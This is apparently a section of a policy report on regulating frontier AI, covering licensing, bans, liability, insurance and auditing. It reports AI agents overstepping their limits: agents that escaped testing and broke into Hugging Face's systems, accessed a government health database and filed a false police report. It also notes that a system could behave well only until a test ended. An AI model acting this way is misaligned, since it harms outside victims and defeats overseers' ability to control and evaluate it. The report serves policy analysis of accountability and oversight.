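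As described, the bill requires a licence only for deployment, so it would not have covered the test behind the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, goes further. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

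Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects of both bills. Trump has opposed federal legislation on AI safety and could veto either one.

### Banning some development outright

A licence makes sense only if some evidence could persuade the agency to grant it. That evidence is hard to specify for a system far more capable than any human. The developer couldn't safely test how the system behaves when nobody can stop it, and a system that understood the test could behave well until it was over. If no application could succeed, a ban would have the same effect as a licensing requirement, and it would spare the agency years of pressure to approve something it cannot assess.

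In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill needs to cover precursors because a ban on finished superintelligence alone would take effect too late. This is also the weakest part of the bill, since existing products may already have some of these traits. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

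A ban is also slower to correct than a licensing system. An agency can approve a system once researchers learn how to show that it is safe, while Congress would have to repeal or amend a ban. People who expect companies to pressure any agency that can approve systems into giving in may see this slowness as an advantage. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so it would prevent the danger only if other leading countries adopted it too.

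The SAFE AI Act falls between licensing each model and a general ban. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. Casar has also called for such a ban. It would be a common limit on speed, the kind of measure that reduced risk most in Gan's model of competing developers, and automated research would be easier to define than superintelligence. Enforcing the ban would be harder than checking a product before launch, because a company can automate its research without releasing anything, and officials would learn of it only if they had inspectors or informants inside.

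## Liability, insurance and independent auditors

A government that does not know how to write a safety standard can leave much of the judgement to others. Courts can make developers pay for the harm their models cause, insurers can charge careless developers more, and private auditors can examine models on the public's behalf. These arrangements still need some law, because without it a developer could refuse to buy insurance or to let an auditor in.

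### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries outside contracts, has two main standards of liability. Under negligence, an injured person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test, under which reasonable care means taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. US courts apply this standard to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

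Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and a better test environment costing $40 million would reduce the chance to 1%. The environment would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so a careful developer would buy it. The table gives the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming courts always identify the developer and apply the standard correctly.

| | Buys the measure | Skips it |
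|---|---|---|
| Negligence, developer with over $5 billion to lose | 40 | 150 |
| Strict liability, same developer | 90 | 150 |
| Negligence, developer with $1 billion to lose | 40 | 30 |
| Strict liability, same developer | 50 | 30 |

Under either standard, the richer developer would buy the measure. But under negligence it would then owe nothing for the remaining 1% chance of harm, which costs outsiders $50 million on average. If the model earns $70 million, the developer makes $30 million by releasing it, which is less than the outsiders' expected loss. Strict liability would turn that profit into a $20 million loss, so the developer would hold the model back until it was safer. But if customers gained $100 million more from the model than they paid for it, strict liability would block a worthwhile release.

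Strict liability also gives developers a reason to research which precautions work while nobody knows. A judge in a negligence case can ask whether a developer skipped a known precaution, but can hardly blame it for failing to invent a better test. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm in both cases. The injured person also has less to prove about what went on inside the company.

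Both standards fail for the developer with $1 billion to lose, because a 3% chance of losing $1 billion costs it only $30 million on average. Larger damages after a disaster would not change this, since the company would already have lost everything.

### Damages for a near miss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would bring strict liability. He also wants them to add punitive damages to compensation when a model causes a modest harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil would not in these cases.

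Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but no court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. If the same practices also have a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident, a court could charge the developer $10 billion for each smaller accident. The developer would then expect to pay 10% × $10 billion = $1 billion a year, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, and it would pay while it was still in business.

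The method works only if preventing the small accident also makes the large one less likely. Otherwise, a developer might fix the visible fault and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Weil would therefore award the highest damages in cases where the precautions needed to prevent the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced that risk.

The 1 in 10,000 figure would be hard to establish in court. If one expert witness puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award could be $100 billion or $1 billion, and a jury has little basis for choosing between them. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, which would allow about $45 million on a $5 million loss. In 1993 the court had upheld $10 million on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme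 could have done much more damage. That case gives Weil's proposal some support, though the judges were considering a likely harm rather than a remote one.

Causation is easier to prove for some harms than for others. If an AI agent breaks into a server, logs can show where the attack came from. If a human attacker consulted two chatbots and a textbook, a court has to decide whether the attack would have happened without either chatbot, and whether the developer should be liable for someone else's crime. Weil favours a broad view of which misuse a developer could foresee, which would help plaintiffs on the second question.

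Lawsuits are also slow. A case can take five years, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. Liability can still make developers more careful before any judgment if they expect to pay damages, but a proposal that no court has adopted gives them little reason to expect that.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that could do more harm. This solves the problem of the developer with $1 billion to lose. If the law makes it buy $5 billion of cover, an insurer will charge at least $150 million without the better test environment and about $50 million with it, so the developer saves $100 million by spending $40 million on the test environment. The insurer also has a reason to check that the environment exists.

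If a law requires developers to carry insurance and no insurer will sell it, they can't lawfully release their models. Insurers would then decide which models reach the market, much as a licensing agency does, but with no duty to explain their decisions to the public. That might happen soon after such a law passed, because insurers are already excluding AI risks from their policies.

Catastrophes are the hardest losses to insure. Insurers rely on most losses happening separately, but one flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of their customers on the same day. No insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. The Price-Anderson Act addresses a similar problem in the American nuclear industry by combining insurance with contributions from every reactor operator and a limit on liability. In 2024 each reactor site carried $500 million of cover, and the operators' contributions would have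 raised the total to about $16 billion. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress would decide what to do about any further damage. A limit like this keeps insurers in the market by leaving the worst losses with the public.

Weil's punitive damages are meant to make developers take that uninsurable part into account. But a $10 billion award would bankrupt the smaller developer in the example, and California does not let companies insure against punitive damages. A legislature that wanted both parts of his scheme would have to change that rule.

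### The lawsuits over escaped agents

On 29 September 2026 a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. This seems to be the first public lawsuit to blame a developer for damage done by its own rogue AI, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

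LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two California laws. The state's computer crime statute prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission, and the Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. Under the second law, they can get a court order and sometimes their money back, but not damages. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's systems, whether directly or through its agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

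A third California law, in force since January 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes the most obvious excuse, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees or officers knew what was happening or deliberately avoided finding out. The dates may be its best evidence. According to LASST's complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. A judge could decide that OpenAI knew by then that its agents were escaping, but it is less clear that it knew they would break into another company.

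LASST must also prove a loss of its own. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. But the law barring the autonomy defence refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI may argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

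Hugging Face would find it easier to prove an injury, but it is not a party to the case. Whitmer told *WIRED* that there were "structural reasons" for its inaction. A company that hosts models for the whole industry may not want to sue one of the industry's largest developers. Liability is weak if victims are reluctant to sue, but the prospect of a very large award under Weil's proposal might persuade them to.

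On 12 November four other nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These nonprofits also ask for a court order instead of damages, so neither case will establish how much a developer owes the people its agents harm.

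An injured company that did want damages could have trouble under ordinary negligence law, because US courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. Several lawmakers want to change the rules. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help outsiders bring claims against AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including the California law that LASST relies on.

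Europe has partly retreated on AI liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Italian MEP Brando Benifei and notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, impose strict liability for defective software. But only individuals can claim, and only over products that a company has supplied to others, so a business attacked during an internal test could not claim under them.

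### Regulators that developers hire

Courts act after harm has occurred. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to get outside judgement earlier. Under this scheme, the government sets the required result but not the method. Private organisations apply for a licence to act as regulators by showing that their methods achieve the result. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

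For driverless cars, the target could be a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might require a million miles of simulated driving, and another might monitor cars on the road. If both met the target, carmakers would choose the cheaper one, so regulators would compete to find better methods. Private regulators could also pay higher salaries than a public agency and change their rules without waiting for a legislature.

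The scheme needs a result that the government can measure. Officials can count car crashes but not catastrophes that have not happened yet, so they could count warning signs instead, such as how often a developer's agents enter outside systems without permission. A private regulator judged on that measure might become good at preventing break-ins but learn little about biological weapons.

American lawmakers have taken up parts of this idea. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations to test models. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a federal draft that would require twice-yearly audits of large developers, though a company that spends enormous sums but has no revenue could escape the audits.

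*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives the main argument for private verifiers over government testers. Nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough, so the methods have to be invented, and a paying market would attract the money and talent to invent them. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The small number of developers is also a problem for the market, because a private regulator with two clients can't easily afford to lose one.

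### Choosing a lenient auditor

If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that finds too many problems may lose its clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this effect in a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

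For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

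Most of these auditing practices would work for AI. A public authority could assign auditors to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get roughly the same number, but two teams can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A second team could at least check whether the first had run the tests it described.

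Anthropic's draft bill goes less far. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This rules out a bonus for a good report but does not obviously stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. The bill would also make evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours of completing an assessment, so a lenient evaluator that kept quiet about such a danger would be breaking the law.

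A legislature can make the problem of lenient audits worse by attaching legal benefits to certification. SB 813, a California bill of 2025 that did not become law, originally offered developers a defence against some injury claims if a licensed private body had certified their models. Such a defence gives companies a reason to accept audits, but it also makes a lenient auditor's certificate worth a great deal of money.

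### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators began working inside two frontier developers in the autumn of 2026, without any law requiring it. Six METR staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, which compared them to the examiners that banking regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

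OpenAI made agreements in November with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are better than those of OpenAI's summer investigation, in which METR and Redwood Research had to leave out the irregular activity in May. But an agreed scope can still exclude whatever a company least wants outsiders to examine. The comparison with bank examiners also fails on the most important point, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has to consider whether it will lose access if it writes a harsh report.

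Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The White House Accord had already asked for such auditors without setting standards for them, and the deadline does not add any.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Anthropic's draft bill | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Six METR staff | Four organisations | Evaluators registered with the government | Government evaluators |
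| What they examine | Whatever their employee-like access allows | What each has agreed with OpenAI | The developer and its frontier models, periodically | Models before internal or external use |
| What a bad finding can lead to | A public report, with narrow redactions | A public report, perhaps redacted or delayed | A government block, if the danger is imminent and severe | A government block |

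A legal mandate would cover developers that have not invited any outside evaluators. It could also let the evaluator or a public authority set the scope, make it an offence to withhold records, and require that the unredacted findings go to officials who can act on them. A company could still keep real trade secrets from the public, but it would no longer decide alone what counts as a trade secret.

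### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against the government's safety standards, with civil penalties for violations.

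Government evaluators don't need to please a client, which removes the main danger of private auditing. An administration that favours one company or dislikes another could still pressure them. The government would also have to compete with developers to hire the same people.

The draft combines these inspections with liability. According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face attack. If the final text requires no proof of fault, Hugging Face could claim compensation without showing that anyone at OpenAI had been careless or knew about the attack, which would avoid LASST's difficulty with the word "knowingly".

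The rule might not help the victims of misuse. When a model gives a terrorist the instructions he asked for, it has done what its user intended, and a court would have to decide whether "unintended" means unintended by the user or by the developer. Liability alone also would not make a developer pay for more damage than it can afford, so the bill would need an insurance requirement to cover the largest harms.

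Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. How well its two halves work together could depend on whether a developer can defend itself in court by pointing out that government evaluators had approved its model. Allowing that defense would leave victims without compensation when an evaluator made a mistake, while ruling it out would give developers a reason to keep looking for dangers after their models passed the tests.
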